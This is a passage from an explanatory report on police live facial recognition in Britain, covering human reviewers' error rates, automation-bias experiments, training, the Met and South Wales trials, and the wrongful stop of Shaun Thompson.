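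Edakoth and colleagues found that the false matches the software rated most highly also fooled the most people. A 2023 study by Towler and colleagues had suggested the opposite. In that study, pairs of different people that ten open-source algorithms rated as more alike tended to look less alike to humans. If this were generally true, people would easily dismiss the software's most serious mistakes. But the study included only seven pairs of different people, and Edakoth and colleagues covered a much wider range of scores.

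Their result also fits a prediction that some of the same researchers made in *COVID-19 masks increase the influence of face recognition algorithm decisions* (Barragan, Howard and colleagues, 2022). They suggested that false matches at strict settings would be rare but hard for people to detect, because the two people matched would probably share features that humans notice.

### How many mistakes get past both the software and the reviewer?

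A strict threshold can still be a good idea even if reviewers have a higher error rate with it. Suppose the software makes a million comparisons between different people. If the threshold lets through one false match in 1,000 comparisons, reviewers receive 1,000 false matches. About 900 of these fall in the loosest band, 90 in the middle band and nine in the strictest. One scores higher than the pairs that Edakoth and colleagues tested.

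The results below assume that reviewers accept false matches at the rates in the study, and that they accept those in the untested band at 21%, the same rate as in the strictest band.

| Threshold: false match rate | False matches sent to reviewers | Wrongly accepted | Share wrongly accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | about 88 | 9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 100 | about 11 | 11% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 10 | about 2 | 21% |

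Moving from the loosest threshold in the table to the strictest reduces the mistakes that get past both checks from about 88 to two. The reviewer catches more than 900 errors at the loosest threshold and only about eight at the strictest. The stricter threshold is much safer overall, even though reviewers miss a larger share of the remaining false matches. It would stop being safer only if the police trusted the reviewer more because there were fewer false matches.

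The system can also miss wanted people. With the good photographs in this study, all four algorithms missed no more than about 1% of true matches at any of the thresholds. The trade-off between false matches and missed ones would probably be worse with street images.

Live facial recognition may well need a stricter threshold than any in the table. To stay within the 0.1% limit on false alerts, a force with 1,000 images on its watchlist needs a false match rate no higher than about one in a million, and a longer list needs a lower rate. False alerts at that threshold would score above the strictest band in the study, where Edakoth and colleagues expect people to do even worse. The comparison is only approximate, because a blurred or badly lit street image could get a high score for reasons that have little to do with how alike two people look.

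### Can these error rates be applied to police officers?

The 21% figure does not estimate how often officers accept false alerts. Edakoth and colleagues chose the highest-scoring false matches in each band, so a typical pair from the same band would probably be easier to reject. They also tested members of the public, and they expect trained examiners to do better.

In other ways, the volunteers had an easier job than an officer on the street. The photographs were sharp and well lit, nobody had to hurry, and the software's answer could not influence them. It's hard to say whether these advantages outweigh the difficulty of the pairs.

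The proportion of false matches also affects how well people spot them. Nine of the 12 pairs showed different people, which may have encouraged volunteers to answer "different". Officers may face the opposite situation, with most alerts correct. White and colleagues cite laboratory research in which people checking photo ID became worse at detecting mismatches when only 10% of the checks involved one. If the software is usually right, reviewers could therefore get used to accepting matches and find its rare mistakes harder to catch.

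### Does training help?

The usual response to poor human accuracy is a training course. *Do professional facial image comparison training courses work?* (Towler, Kemp and colleagues, 2019) reviewed 11 courses, most of them from police, passport, border and other government agencies, and tested four. Fewer than half of the 11 taught trainees that comparing unfamiliar faces is difficult.

Two one-hour online courses made no difference to the accuracy of 60 students. A half-day course for 204 staff at an Australian government agency didn't help either, although 93% of those staff believed they had improved. A course like this could do some harm if it makes reviewers more confident in their mistakes.

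A three-day course at a British police service did slightly better. The 32 trainees improved on a standard test with clear photographs taken on the same day, but not on images like those in their casework, such as a custody photograph next to a CCTV still. After the course they got 72% of the casework-style comparisons right, compared with 71% for students who had taken courses already known to be ineffective.

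A much shorter exercise has had better results. Towler, Keshwa and colleagues (2021) taught novices to concentrate on the ears and on marks such as scars, freckles and blemishes, the features that professional examiners find most useful. The training took six minutes and improved accuracy by 6%. Another group learned to look at face shape and the mouth instead and did not improve, according to UNSW's *The six-minute training hack that can improve face recognition skills* (2021). Carragher, Towler and colleagues (2022), in *Masked face identification is improved by diagnostic feature training*, found that a version lasting less than two minutes improved accuracy on masked faces by about 5%.

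*Identity in the spotlight* (2026) notes that not every study of feature training has found a benefit. The method also depends on the features being visible. Hair or a hat can cover the ears, and a freckle may not be visible in an image with only 20 pixels between the eyes. The training might be more useful to an engagement officer who is standing in front of the person and can compare their ears with the watchlist photograph.

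The evidence is mixed on whether giving reviewers several photographs of the wanted person improves their decisions. In some of the experiments described in *Search efforts and face recognition* (2024), the extra photographs helped people accept more true matches without accepting more false ones. In others, people accepted more of both, or the extra photographs made no difference.

Feedback has more support. White and colleagues cite studies in which people became more accurate after learning which of their answers were right. Towler and colleagues (2019) also cite research in which weaker performers improved after working with stronger ones. Police reviewers learn whether they were right when an officer stops someone and checks their identity, but they rarely find out after dismissing an alert.

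### Selecting reviewers and adding a second one

Choosing people who are already good at the task appears to help more than the short courses do. Dunn and colleagues gave three online tests to 1,600 employees of the New South Wales Police Force. Only 15 met the strict standard of an exceptional score on all three tests, while 54 met a looser standard based on their average score.

The researchers then tried many of them on the passport task from White and colleagues' study. The 11 participants from the strict group were right 73.4% of the time, compared with 65.4% for all 38 who had passed the looser standard. Both groups did far better than ordinary passport officers, who were right 48% of the time, but nobody got every list right. A force that wanted only the strict group would have few people to choose from, since fewer than 1% of those tested qualified.

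A second opinion can also help. On the forensic test in Towler and colleagues' 2023 study, laboratories that submitted a group decision scored 97.4%, compared with 91% for individual examiners. When the researchers averaged the separate ratings of two or three experts, accuracy was similarly high, which suggests that much of the benefit came from combining independent judgements.

Under the EU's two-person rule, both people have to confirm the match. If two reviewers each accept 21% of false matches and their mistakes are unrelated, both will accept only about 4%. But if each accepts 67% of true matches, both will accept only 45%, so the police would lose more than half of the correct identifications. In practice their mistakes will be related, because a look-alike that fools one person is likely to fool another. The second reviewer will catch even fewer errors if they already know that the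 software flagged the match and a colleague confirmed it.

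## Does knowing the system's answer change the reviewer's judgement?

Most people in the studies so far compared faces without knowing what any software had concluded, whereas an officer who receives an alert always knows. Experiments can isolate the effect of this knowledge by showing people the same pairs of faces with different answers from the software, or with no answer.

### How much did wrong labels reduce accuracy?

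In *Human–Computer Interaction in Face Matching*, Fysh and Bindemann (2018) report three experiments done with passport e-gates in mind, where border staff check the results of automatic comparisons. Each experiment tested 30 students at the University of Kent. The students judged 210 pairs of faces, of which only 15 showed different people. Each pair had a green "same", red "different" or yellow "unresolved" label. In the first two experiments, 60% of the labels were correct, 20% were wrong and 20% were "unresolved".

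All the students knew that some labels were wrong. The researchers told the first group to ignore the labels and the second group to check each pair carefully before answering. The table gives the share of correct answers.

| Instruction | What the pair showed | Correct label | "Unresolved" | Wrong label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore the labels | Same person | 81% | 76% | 72% |
| Ignore the labels | Different people | 69% | 63% | 61% |
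| Check carefully | Same person | 85% | 74% | 66% |
| Check carefully | Different people | 70% | 69% | 48% |

The students who tried to ignore the labels did not fully succeed. Those who checked carefully seem to have been swayed more, although the difference was not statistically significant. When two different people were labelled "same", as in a false alert, the students who checked got only 48% right. A correct "different" label hardly helped them.

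In the third experiment, Fysh and Bindemann tried to build trust in the labels. Students learned after each of the first 70 pairs whether they had been right, and they saw no wrong labels until the last 70 pairs. Wrong labels then cut accuracy by 25 percentage points for true matches and by 39 points for pairs of different people. The 39-point figure is uncertain because each student saw only one pair of different people wrongly labelled "same" in that block. Police reviewers are likely to encounter errors in a similar way, after a long run of correct alerts.

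### Do reviewers lower their standards or get worse at comparing faces?

The term "automation bias" covers two effects. A reviewer who sees the software's answer may become more willing to say "same" about any pair, which is a change in the criterion, *c*. Or the reviewer may look less carefully and become worse at telling true matches from false ones, which is a drop in sensitivity, *d'*.

| Reviewer | True matches accepted | False matches accepted | *d'* | *c* |
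|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the software's answer | 84% | 16% | 2 | 0 |
| Readier to say "same" | 93% | 31% | 2 | −0.5 |
| Worse at comparing faces | 69% | 31% | 1 | 0 |

Knowing the system's answer has nearly doubled the share of false matches that each reviewer accepts, from 16% to 31%. The reviewer who has become readier to accept matches can return to accepting 84% of true matches and 16% of false ones by requiring stronger evidence. The reviewer who has become worse at comparing faces can also get back to 16% by being stricter, but will then accept only 50% of true matches. That reviewer needs something that improves the comparison, such as clearer images or more time. A supervisor who knew only the 31% figure could easily choose the wrong remedy.

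Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020), in *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, measured the two effects separately. They gave 376 paid volunteers 12 difficult pairs of faces and excluded 33 people who failed an easy test with celebrity faces. A control group saw no labels. The other volunteers saw a "same" or "different" label on each pair, presented as the decision of a computer or another person. Each pair was labelled "same" for half of these volunteers and "different" for the other half, so the labels contained no useful information.

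| Label | True matches accepted | False matches accepted | *d'* | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 19% | 1.39 | 0.16 |
| "Same" | 72% | 25% | 1.24 | 0.05 |
| "Different" | 66% | 17% | 1.38 | 0.27 |

The labels clearly shifted the criterion, while the differences in sensitivity were small enough to be due to chance. Howard and colleagues concluded that the labels changed how much resemblance people required and did not distract them from the faces. That is probably right, but sensitivity was lowest with the "same" label, and the study cannot rule out a modest loss of ability to tell faces apart.

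This helps to interpret Fysh and Bindemann's results, in which wrong labels made students less accurate with both kinds of pair. Leaning towards the label could produce this pattern without any loss of ability, because a wrong label is "different" on a true match and "same" on a false match. Grouping Howard and colleagues' figures by whether the label was correct makes *d'* appear to fall from about 1.5 with correct labels to 1.1 with wrong ones, even though the volunteers were about equally good at comparing faces whether the label was "same" or "different".

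### Do people rely on the software more when the comparison is harder?

Some of the same researchers repeated the experiment during the pandemic with a digital mask over one of the two faces (*COVID-19 masks increase the influence of face recognition algorithm decisions*). The 150 participants again saw random labels. Without masks, the difference in *c* between pairs labelled "same" and pairs labelled "different" was 0.21, almost the same as in the earlier study. With masks, it was 0.45, and people accepted 33% of false matches labelled "same" but only 13% of those labelled "different".

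People who saw masked faces were less accurate than those who saw whole faces, but just as confident. If officers respond the same way, a reviewer comparing a half-covered face may not notice that they are relying more on the software.

A second experiment, with 497 people, tested whether telling reviewers about the software's accuracy helped. When the faces were masked, those who believed it was right 65% of the time shifted their criterion by 0.16 between the two labels, and those who believed it was right 95% of the time by 0.25. Both figures are well below 0.45, but the researchers report a significant reduction only for the 65% group. Police would normally be told that their software is far more accurate than 65%, so a warning about errors may help them less.

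Time pressure also increases reliance on the system. In *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025) showed 129 adults in the United States 78 pairs of faces for two, five or ten seconds each. After each pair disappeared, participants gave an initial answer, saw a simulated recognition system's answer and then gave a final answer. The researchers told them, truthfully, that the system was right 92.3% of the time.

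After a two-second look, people switched between "same" and "different" on 17.7% of pairs, compared with 14.8% after ten seconds. They switched most when they were unsure. When the system was wrong, people adopted its answer 33% of the time if their own had been a guess and 7% if they had been certain.

It is less clear that hurried reviewers accept more of the system's mistakes. Seeing a wrong answer reduced accuracy by 44% in relative terms after two seconds and by 31% after ten, but this difference was not statistically significant, and the system made only two errors at each speed.

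### What happens when false matches are rare?

Suppose 99% of alerts are right and a reviewer sees ten in a shift. The reviewer will see a false alert about once every ten shifts. Agreeing with the software will nearly always be correct, and the reviewer will get very little practice at rejecting alerts.

People can miss a much larger share of face mismatches when mismatches are rare. Mueller, Hancock and colleagues (2024), in *Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches*, cite an experiment by Papesh and Goldinger in which people missed 25% of mismatches when these made up half the pairs, and nearly 50% when they made up a tenth. They add that other researchers have found the same effect in professionals.

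People can develop a tendency to say "match" without seeing a system's answer. Fysh and Bindemann (2017), in *Effects of time pressure and time passage on face-matching accuracy*, gave people face pairs with few mismatches and no automated answer. Participants became more likely to say "match" as the session went on, separately from the effect of time pressure. The effect of rare mismatches would therefore remain even if police hid the software's answer, as long as reviewers knew or learned that most pairs were true matches.

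Mueller and colleagues combined rare mismatches with real software. Their participants, all Londoners, judged 160 pairs of faces, of which 16 showed different people. The researchers told participants that about 10% of the pairs were mismatches and that the software had been more than 99.9% accurate on similar tests. The software made no mistakes on these pairs. Participants first judged each pair without help, then saw the software's result and judged the pair again. One group of 54 saw a similarity score, while another of 56 saw only "match" or "mismatch".

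The software improved sensitivity by about the same amount in both groups. Nobody got every pair right, although anyone could have done so by always agreeing with the software. The group that saw only "match" or "mismatch" was more inclined to say "match" and missed more mismatches. This tendency appeared within the first 40 pairs, even in answers people gave before seeing the software's result for that pair, so it seems to have carried over from earlier pairs.

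Mueller and colleagues attribute the difference to showing one group only a verdict, which did not indicate how close a pair was to the threshold. But in their third experiment, 111 people judged the same pairs without software, and their tendency to say "match" did not differ significantly from that of the group that saw only verdicts. The rarity of mismatches may therefore have produced most of the bias, and the similarity scores may have reduced it. The software was always right, so the study could not show whether either group would have caught a false match.

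### Which experiments found weaker effects?

Two recent experiments on retrospective searches suggest that people do not always follow the software's scores. In Stewart and Kukucka (2025), *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches*, 149 American adults compared a picture of a robbery suspect with three look-alikes. The researchers randomly assigned the look-alikes confidence scores of 98, 90 and 84. Participants rated the face with the highest score as the most similar to the suspect, at 4.2 out of 7 on average, compared with 3.2 for the face with the lowest score. But when they had to say which man was the robber, they chose each of the three about equally often.

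The scores changed how similar the faces seemed to participants but not whom they accused. This result is hard to rely on because only 14% of participants passed a memory check on the details shown with the faces, and some may barely have noticed the scores.

In a second task, the researchers attached invented background information to the faces. Participants most often picked the candidate described as having committed similar crimes. This may matter for live alerts too, since British Transport Police show reviewers why the person on the watchlist is of interest, which has no bearing on whether the two faces match.

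For *Testing the effects of presentation modality and presence of similarity percentages*, Naser, Tessitore and colleagues (2026) built a replica of the search system that Italian police use. In it, 180 non-expert participants each looked for ten faces in lists of 50 candidates. Some saw similarity percentages, some saw them with an instruction to ignore them, and some saw none. The percentages made no statistically significant difference to accuracy overall.

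When participants viewed candidates one at a time, 65% of answers were correct without percentages, 58% with them and 48% with them and an instruction to ignore them. Showing the percentages may have lowered accuracy, but each combination of layout and instruction had only 20 participants, so the study could easily have missed a real effect or produced this one by chance. Participants also had to sort through a long list, whereas a live alert shows a single candidate.

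### Can it be right to defer to the software?

Following advice from a more accurate source is often sensible, and judged by accuracy, participants in Hua and colleagues' experiment deferred to the system too little. They were right 65.3% of the time alone and 78.9% of the time after seeing the system's answer. The system alone was right 92.3% of the time, so a participant who always agreed with it would have done much better than average. Participants switched to a correct answer from the system 1,513 times and gave up a correct answer of their own for a wrong one 138 times.

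Whether a police reviewer should defer to the software depends on how often its alerts are right. Suppose a reviewer errs as often as the volunteers in Edakoth and colleagues' study, who accepted 67% of true matches and 21% of the most convincing false ones. If 990 of 1,000 alerts are right, this reviewer will think the faces differ in about 327 of the correct alerts and eight of the wrong ones. So when the reviewer and the software disagree, the software is right about 98% of the time.

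If only 470 of the 1,000 alerts are right, the reviewer will reject about 155 correct alerts and 419 wrong ones. The software is then right in only 27% of disagreements, so deferring to it would be a mistake. For this reviewer, the threshold is about 71%. When a smaller share of alerts is right, the reviewer's judgement of "different" is more likely to be correct than the alert.

This calculation treats every doubt as equally strong, but real doubts vary in strength. A vague feeling that the noses differ should not outweigh software that is right 99% of the time. With software that accurate, a match becomes less likely than not only if the reviewer notices something at least 99 times as common in false matches as in true ones. A permanent scar visible in only one of two clear, recent pictures might qualify. A reviewer who usually agrees with good software can therefore still be useful, if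 they look for decisive differences and act on them.

The officer's decision should also depend on how much harm each mistake would do. If wrongly stopping someone does more harm than missing the person on the watchlist, less doubt should be enough for the officer not to approach.

A reviewer who always agrees with the software lets every false alert through, even if deferring to it is rational. If 1% of alerts are wrong, 1% of the resulting approaches will be to the wrong person, just as they would be without the reviewer. A police force may have good reasons to want its officers to trust accurate software, but it can't then count their agreement as independent evidence that the match is right.

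### Do these results apply to police officers?

All the experiments in this section that showed an answer with the faces tested students or members of the public. Mueller and colleagues called for a study with police officers and Border Force staff, and Hua and colleagues called for tests of people with professional experience. The size of the effect in trained reviewers is still unknown.

The effect could be smaller or larger among professional reviewers. In Mueller and colleagues' study, people who were better at matching faces alone also made better use of the software, so a force that selected its reviewers carefully might get better decisions. But *Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams* found that novices trusted the system more after using it, and suggests that professionals who use such systems regularly may trust them more still.

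Being good at recognising faces may not protect people from being influenced by someone else's judgement. Curley, Breese and colleagues (2025), in *The effects of contextual bias on face recognition decisions*, showed 195 people short CCTV-style videos, followed by a face to identify. Before some decisions, participants read a statement, supposedly from a super-recogniser, that the face did or did not match. Correctly telling people that the face matched made them more accurate and more confident, and stronger face recognition ability did not reduce the influence of the statements. However, only one participant scored at the level of a super-recogniser, so the study provides little evidence about the most capable reviewers.

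Unlike the participants, police reviewers never see a "different" label, because the software raises no alert when it finds no match. The most relevant comparison is therefore between a false match labelled "same" and the same false match with no answer from the system. In Howard and colleagues' study, the label raised wrong acceptances from 19% to 25%. In the mask study, it raised them from 14% to 21% for uncovered faces. In Fysh and Bindemann's experiments, wrong acceptances were higher with "same" labels than with "unresolved" ones, rising from 37% to 39% when students tried to ignore the labels and from 31% to 52% when they checked them.

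The experiments don't show whether the increase for police would be closer to a few percentage points, which would be a modest problem, or to 21, which would seriously weaken the check. Most used invented answers or errors chosen by the researchers, while real false alerts are likely to involve people who look alike. Most also used labels that were wrong far more often than good software should be, which would tend to make participants trust the labels less than officers trust an alert.

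The consequences of a mistake could also change officers' behaviour. Mueller and colleagues suggest that border staff may be less inclined to say "match" because they know how serious it is to let someone through on another person's passport. An officer reviewing a live alert has the opposite incentive, because saying "different" may let a wanted person leave.

Unlike the participants, the engagement officer has the person present and can see the face from several angles, compare height and build, and ask a question. The comparison is still not easy. Curley and colleagues cite a study in which people compared CCTV footage with someone in the same room. In that study, 22% missed a true match and 17% accepted the wrong person.

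The engagement officer may also hear the operator's view before forming their own. In Howard and colleagues' experiment, decisions that supposedly came from another person swayed volunteers almost exactly as much as decisions from a computer, even though more volunteers said they distrusted other people's ability to identify faces than said they distrusted a computer's. The experiment did not test the effect of receiving a "same" decision from both a computer and a colleague, as an engagement officer does whenever an operator passes on an alert as a match.

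## What have officers done with live alerts on the street?

The laboratory volunteers never had to approach a stranger, so researchers have to observe officers at work to learn what they do with a real alert. Between 2016 and 2019, the Metropolitan Police ran ten trials of LFR as live operations, with real watchlists and arrests. Pete Fussey, a sociologist at the University of Essex, observed the last six, in Stratford, Soho and Romford. He spent most of his time with the operators in the control room, usually a van, but also attended briefings and spoke to officers on the street. In *Independent Report on the London Metropolitan Police Service's Trial*, Fussey and Murray (2019) followed the alerts from the control room to the identity check.

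### How many of the stops were right?

The system raised 46 alerts during the six deployments. Fussey and Murray left out three that came before the street officers were in position and one that repeated an earlier match.

| What happened | Number |
|---|---|
| Alerts counted | 42 |
| Officers rejected the match | 16 |
| Officers accepted the match and tried to stop the person | 26 |
| Officers lost the person in the crowd | 4 |
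| Officers stopped the person and checked their identity | 22 |
| The match was wrong | 14 |
| The match was right | 8 |

Operators were supposed to accept an alert if the faces matched "on the balance of probability", meaning a match was more likely than not. But 14 of the 22 people stopped (64%) were not the person on the watchlist. If operators had applied the standard well, most of the stops would have been right.

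Officers did catch some of the software's errors. They rejected 16 alerts, but nobody verified the identities of the people involved, so a few may have been genuine matches. Even if all 16 rejections were correct, officers acted on at least 14 other wrong alerts, so they stopped little more than half of the software's errors. Some of the 16 were also easy to catch, because the faces were of different genders in two of the Soho alerts and of people of different ethnicities in one at Romford.

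Officers accepted the first seven alerts, six of which were wrong. The first rejection came midway through the third deployment, when the watchlist image showed a much older woman than the one who had passed the camera. From then on, officers rejected 16 of 35 alerts. Fussey and Murray saw operators becoming more confident in their judgement. But the watchlists had also grown, from a few hundred images to around 2,000 or more, so the operators may simply have received more alerts that were obviously wrong.

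A correct match did not always justify the stop. Officers arrested seven of the eight correctly matched people, one of them for a lesser offence than the one on the watchlist. The courts had already dealt with the eighth, who was no longer wanted. The police had not updated the list, and the same person set off another alert later that afternoon.

### What was the "presumption to intervene"?

Fussey and Murray use this phrase for officers' tendency to act on an alert unless something prevented it. Officers had no general instruction to do so, and they heard at every briefing that an alert alone did not confirm anyone's identity. At two briefings, however, they also heard strong claims about the software, including that it was "100% effective" at spotting people on the watchlist.

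The tendency arose partly because operators sometimes radioed a description to the street while they were still comparing the faces. This gave the operators time to think and helped street officers keep the person in sight. But every time, street officers tried to stop the person, even when the operators eventually decided that the match was not credible. Fussey and Murray thought operators could have made it clearer whether the message meant "watch her" or "stop her".

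Officers also tended to stop people when operators disagreed about an alert. At Romford, operators disagreed about an alert for a woman, and they had developed an approach of intervening in such cases. Officers lost her in the crowd, and the operators then decided that she was not the person on the list.

In Soho, two operators were looking at the same alert when one left the van to find the person. The other kept comparing the images and concluded that the age difference was too great for a match. By then the first officer had made the stop, and the match proved correct, the only one confirmed that day. Officers rejected six of the other eight alerts and lost the remaining two people in the crowd, so acting as quickly on every alert would probably have led to several wrong stops.

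The previous day, the radio and tablets failed, and an operator ran after someone on foot because he had little time left to catch them. The match was wrong, and when officers reviewed the images later, they found important differences between the two faces.

### Why did a second reviewer not help?

Street officers at Romford were meant to provide a second check, using handheld devices to compare the images with the person after the operator had assessed the alert. But the devices received alerts at the same time as the control room, so both assessments began at once. They also showed possible matches below the system's threshold of 0.55, which the operators did not receive as alerts.

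At least five times during the second Romford deployment, street officers themselves decided to stop someone, in most cases while the operators were still deliberating. One of the people they stopped was a 14-year-old boy in school uniform. Five plainclothes officers surrounded him and led him by the wrists into a side street, where an identity check showed that the match was wrong. A researcher who saw the stop described him as visibly distressed. The operators also judged the match not credible, but only after officers had stopped him.

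Street officers never rejected an operator's decision to stop someone, but they often overruled decisions not to. A second reviewer who only adds stops cannot protect anyone from a false match. In the earlier example, two reviewers each accepted 21% of false matches. About 4% of false matches would lead to a stop if both reviewers had to agree, compared with about 38% if either could order one.

Two of the street officers' five stops were right, compared with six of the other 17, and one of those two was of a wanted person whom the operators had rejected. These numbers are far too small to show whether the officers or the operators were better judges. The problem was that when the two reviewers disagreed, the decision to accept the match outweighed the decision to reject it.

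### Was this automation bias?

Over-reliance on the software is one explanation for the presumption to intervene, but officers had other reasons to act quickly. At Stratford, they stood beneath the cameras or a few metres behind them, so a person who triggered an alert would pass them within seconds. Standing further away would have given operators more time but made it easier to lose people. Fussey and Murray argued that police should prioritise having enough time to assess alerts properly, because most of the identity checks had shown that the software was wrong.

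Boredom may also have contributed. The second Stratford deployment produced only one alert in ten hours, and the dull control room became busy when it arrived. Officers accepted the match, which was wrong. Fussey and Murray suggested measuring whether operators become more likely to accept an alert after a long quiet period.

The trials themselves may also have encouraged stops, because stopping someone was the only reliable way to find out whether the software was right. Officers on an ordinary shift, who aren't testing the software, don't have that reason to follow up a doubtful alert. The observations don't show how much each of these causes contributed, though all of them would make a stop more likely.

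### Why did operators in South Wales dismiss so many alerts?

South Wales Police ran their own trials at around the same time, and their operators seem to have been much more willing to reject alerts. Davies, Innes and Dawson (2018) studied the force's deployments between 2017 and 2018 in *An Evaluation of South Wales Police's Use of Automated Facial Recognition*. During that period, the force replaced its original algorithm with a newer one.

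| Algorithm | Alerts | Operator judged right | Operator judged wrong | Unknown | Arrests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 2,710 | 94 | 1,962 | 654 | 4 |
| New | 146 | 38 | 72 | 36 | 14 |

Operators dismissed 72% of the old algorithm's alerts and about half of the new one's, compared with 38% in London. This shows that operators were willing to overrule the software. However, these judgements come from the operators' logbooks, not from identity checks, so they don't show how often the operators were right.

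The number of alerts probably explains part of the difference. The old algorithm was first used at the 2017 Champions League final in Cardiff, where only 3% of alerts were judged correct. No police force could have sent officers after all of them. Operators who see one wrong alert after another also learn to expect the next to be wrong, but they have good reason to follow up an alert that comes after a ten-hour wait.

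Fussey, Davies and Innes make a similar point in *'Assisted' Facial Recognition and the Reinvention of Suspicion and Discretion*, a 2021 article that combines evidence from the London and South Wales trials. They say that officers' appetite for risk, and so their willingness to intervene, rises and falls with the number of alerts. That number depends on how the police have configured the system, so changing the threshold could alter officers' behaviour as well as the software's error rate.

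In South Wales, operators were also more likely to accept an alert when its similarity score was higher, and this relationship seems to have grown stronger as the system improved. Higher-scoring pairs may have looked more alike, or the scores may have influenced operators who saw them. It is hard to tell which from the logbooks, because they would look much the same in either case.

Davies and colleagues concluded that "assisted" was a better word than "automated" for this kind of facial recognition, because the software made suggestions and operators confirmed or refuted them. That is a fair description of the control room in South Wales, but it fits London less well, because officers there sometimes stopped people before anyone had finished considering the suggestion.

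### Does an alert make officers suspicious before they have looked?

Officers usually become suspicious of someone because of something they have noticed themselves, such as a familiar face or odd behaviour. Fussey and colleagues argue that with LFR, the software makes the first identification and officers become "intermediaries" who interpret a suggestion that came before any intuition of their own. They write that the technology has a "framing and priming role" in how suspicion develops.

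In the example of the woman on the shopping street, the alert gives the officer a police photograph and a reason to stop her before the officer has looked at her properly. The officer can then easily slip into assuming that she should be stopped unless there is a reason not to.

Fussey and colleagues connect this to the older sociological idea of bureaucratic suspicion, in which police look for suspects among people they already have records on instead of following evidence from a particular crime. A watchlist made from custody photographs works in much the same way. A false alert extends that suspicion to someone who may have no record.

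Officers have always acted on radio descriptions and briefings, which, like alerts, give them a suspect before they have seen anyone. But an officer can ask a colleague how sure they are and what they saw. The software shows a score at most, and the officer may not know how to interpret it.

At Romford, officers who had their own view of the images overruled the operators only in favour of the alert, which is the best field evidence for priming. The many rejections in both trials show that the effect has limits. Nobody observed the same officers judging the same faces without an alert, so the field studies cannot measure the size of the effect. The laboratory experiments could make that comparison, but their participants were not police officers.

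### How else did officers decide whom to stop?

Fussey and colleagues argue that officers' discretion in turn shapes what the software can do. Police chose where to put the cameras and whom to look for. According to Computer Weekly's *How police live facial recognition subtly reconfigures suspicion*, the same researchers found that broad watchlist categories gave officers considerable freedom in choosing whom to include. This was one of the problems the Court of Appeal identified in *Bridges*.

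Officers also stopped people who had not triggered an alert. They made eight arrests at the first Romford deployment, and only two followed alerts from the van's cameras. Four of the others were of people who had appeared to avoid the cameras. One of the four had hidden their face with a hood, and an officer checked them against the watchlist with a handheld device and found a match for a serious offence. The other three were arrested for drug offences. The deployment ended early because so many officers were busy with arrests.

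People may avoid a camera because they are guilty or because they value their privacy. Silkie Carlo of Big Brother Watch said in a witness statement that she saw an officer try to stop a passer-by with a covered face near London Bridge in February 2024. She said that when she asked why, the officer accepted that covering one's face was legal but called it "suspicious activity". Holgate and Farbey refused to admit the statement as evidence because it concerned how officers applied the policy, not whether the policy was lawful. A force that reviews only its alerts will miss any such stops.

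### What happened when officers stopped Shaun Thompson?

Thompson's stop near London Bridge on 23 February 2024 is the best-documented wrong stop since the trials. The date comes from Holgate and Farbey's account. Computer Weekly gives the date as February 2025, which cannot be right because Thompson began his legal claim in May 2024.

Thompson volunteers with Street Fathers, a group that tries to keep young people away from violence. Officers stopped him after the system matched him with his brother as he passed the cameras. The brother was on the watchlist because a court had issued a warrant for his arrest. He had allegedly breached his bail after being accused of causing grievous bodily harm to Thompson.

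The officers understandably accepted the match, since Holgate and Farbey describe the facial similarity as high. Their next actions are harder to defend, because they doubted that Thompson was the man on the watchlist but still questioned him, made him prove who he was, and threatened him with arrest when he declined to give his fingerprints.

Thompson showed the officers a copy of his passport photograph on his phone, and they used it to confirm his identity. They ended the encounter after looking at information about his brother on the Police National Computer. Holgate and Farbey do not say whether he showed the photograph before or after officers asked for his fingerprints. According to Computer Weekly, officers held him for almost 30 minutes and repeatedly demanded fingerprint scans even though he had given them several identity documents.

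The officers had some reason to look beyond the passport image. A picture on a phone is weaker evidence than a passport, and a wanted man could carry a picture of his brother's passport. But they could check the police record without Thompson's help, and it eventually settled the matter. Taking his fingerprints required either his cooperation or a legal power. The officers' grounds for threatening him with arrest weakened once they doubted the match and had seen a document that contradicted it.

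Officers had done something similar in the trials. They first asked a matched person for an identity document and used a mobile fingerprint scanner if the person offered none. If the person refused the scan, as someone did at Romford, officers could arrest them and check their identity at a police station. A procedure like this can lead to an arrest on a doubtful match because the person will not help to disprove it.

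Thompson's stop shows why the human check has to continue after an officer decides to approach someone. What officers then learn from the person may be enough to show that the match is wrong. An officer who assumes the match is right until the person disproves it is no longer making the independent judgement that the check depends on.

### Do officers now find false alerts before or after the stop?

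The software has changed a great deal since the trials. According to Holgate and Farbey, the Met used a threshold of 0.6 from 2020 until the summer of 2024 and has used 0.64 since late July of that year. Fussey and Murray published the scores of the alerts in Soho and Romford, which show roughly what a higher threshold would have done. At 0.64, officers would have made none of the nine wrong stops in those four deployments, but they would also have missed five of the eight people they correctly identified. The comparison is rough because the same score may mean different things in different algorithms.

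In May 2026, Lindsey Chiswick, who leads on LFR for the Met and nationally, told Reuters that the force's system had scanned more than 3 million faces in the year to September 2025 and raised ten false alerts, all of which officers had determined to be incorrect (*On London's streets, facial recognition tests the balance between security and liberty*, 2026). "There's never been an arrest on the back of a false alert," she added.

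We can learn little about the human check from the statement that officers found all ten alerts to be wrong, because an alert is only recorded as false once someone has decided that it is. To judge the check, we would need to know whether officers realised each alert was wrong before or after they approached the person, which Reuters did not report.

From the evidence in the Thompson case, Holgate and Farbey record 12 false alerts between 1 January and 10 October 2025. In eight of them, officers engaged someone who was not on the watchlist. The Met recorded no false alerts between 11 September and the end of 2024, so nearly all of Chiswick's ten must be among these 12, if the force counted them in the same way. Since only four of the 12 led to no engagement, officers probably discovered at least six of the ten mistakes only after approaching the person.

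Reviewers caught at most four of the 12 false alerts from the images, or a third, compared with roughly half in the trials. The true number may be lower, since officers might have lost someone in the crowd in some of the four cases without an engagement. The lower share does not show that reviewers have become less careful, because the numbers are small and a stricter threshold leaves fewer false matches but makes the remaining ones harder to spot. It does suggest that the large fall in wrong stops since 2019 came mainly from better software and a higher threshold, not from officers catching a larger share of the software's errors.

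In Soho in December 2018, officers stopped someone on a false match, scanned their fingerprints, found that they were wanted for an offence that would not have qualified for the watchlist, and arrested them. Chiswick's claim about arrests may exclude the trials, or may not count an arrest for a different offence as one "on the back of" a false alert. Thompson's stop is consistent with her claim either way, because officers detained him and threatened him with arrest but did not arrest him.

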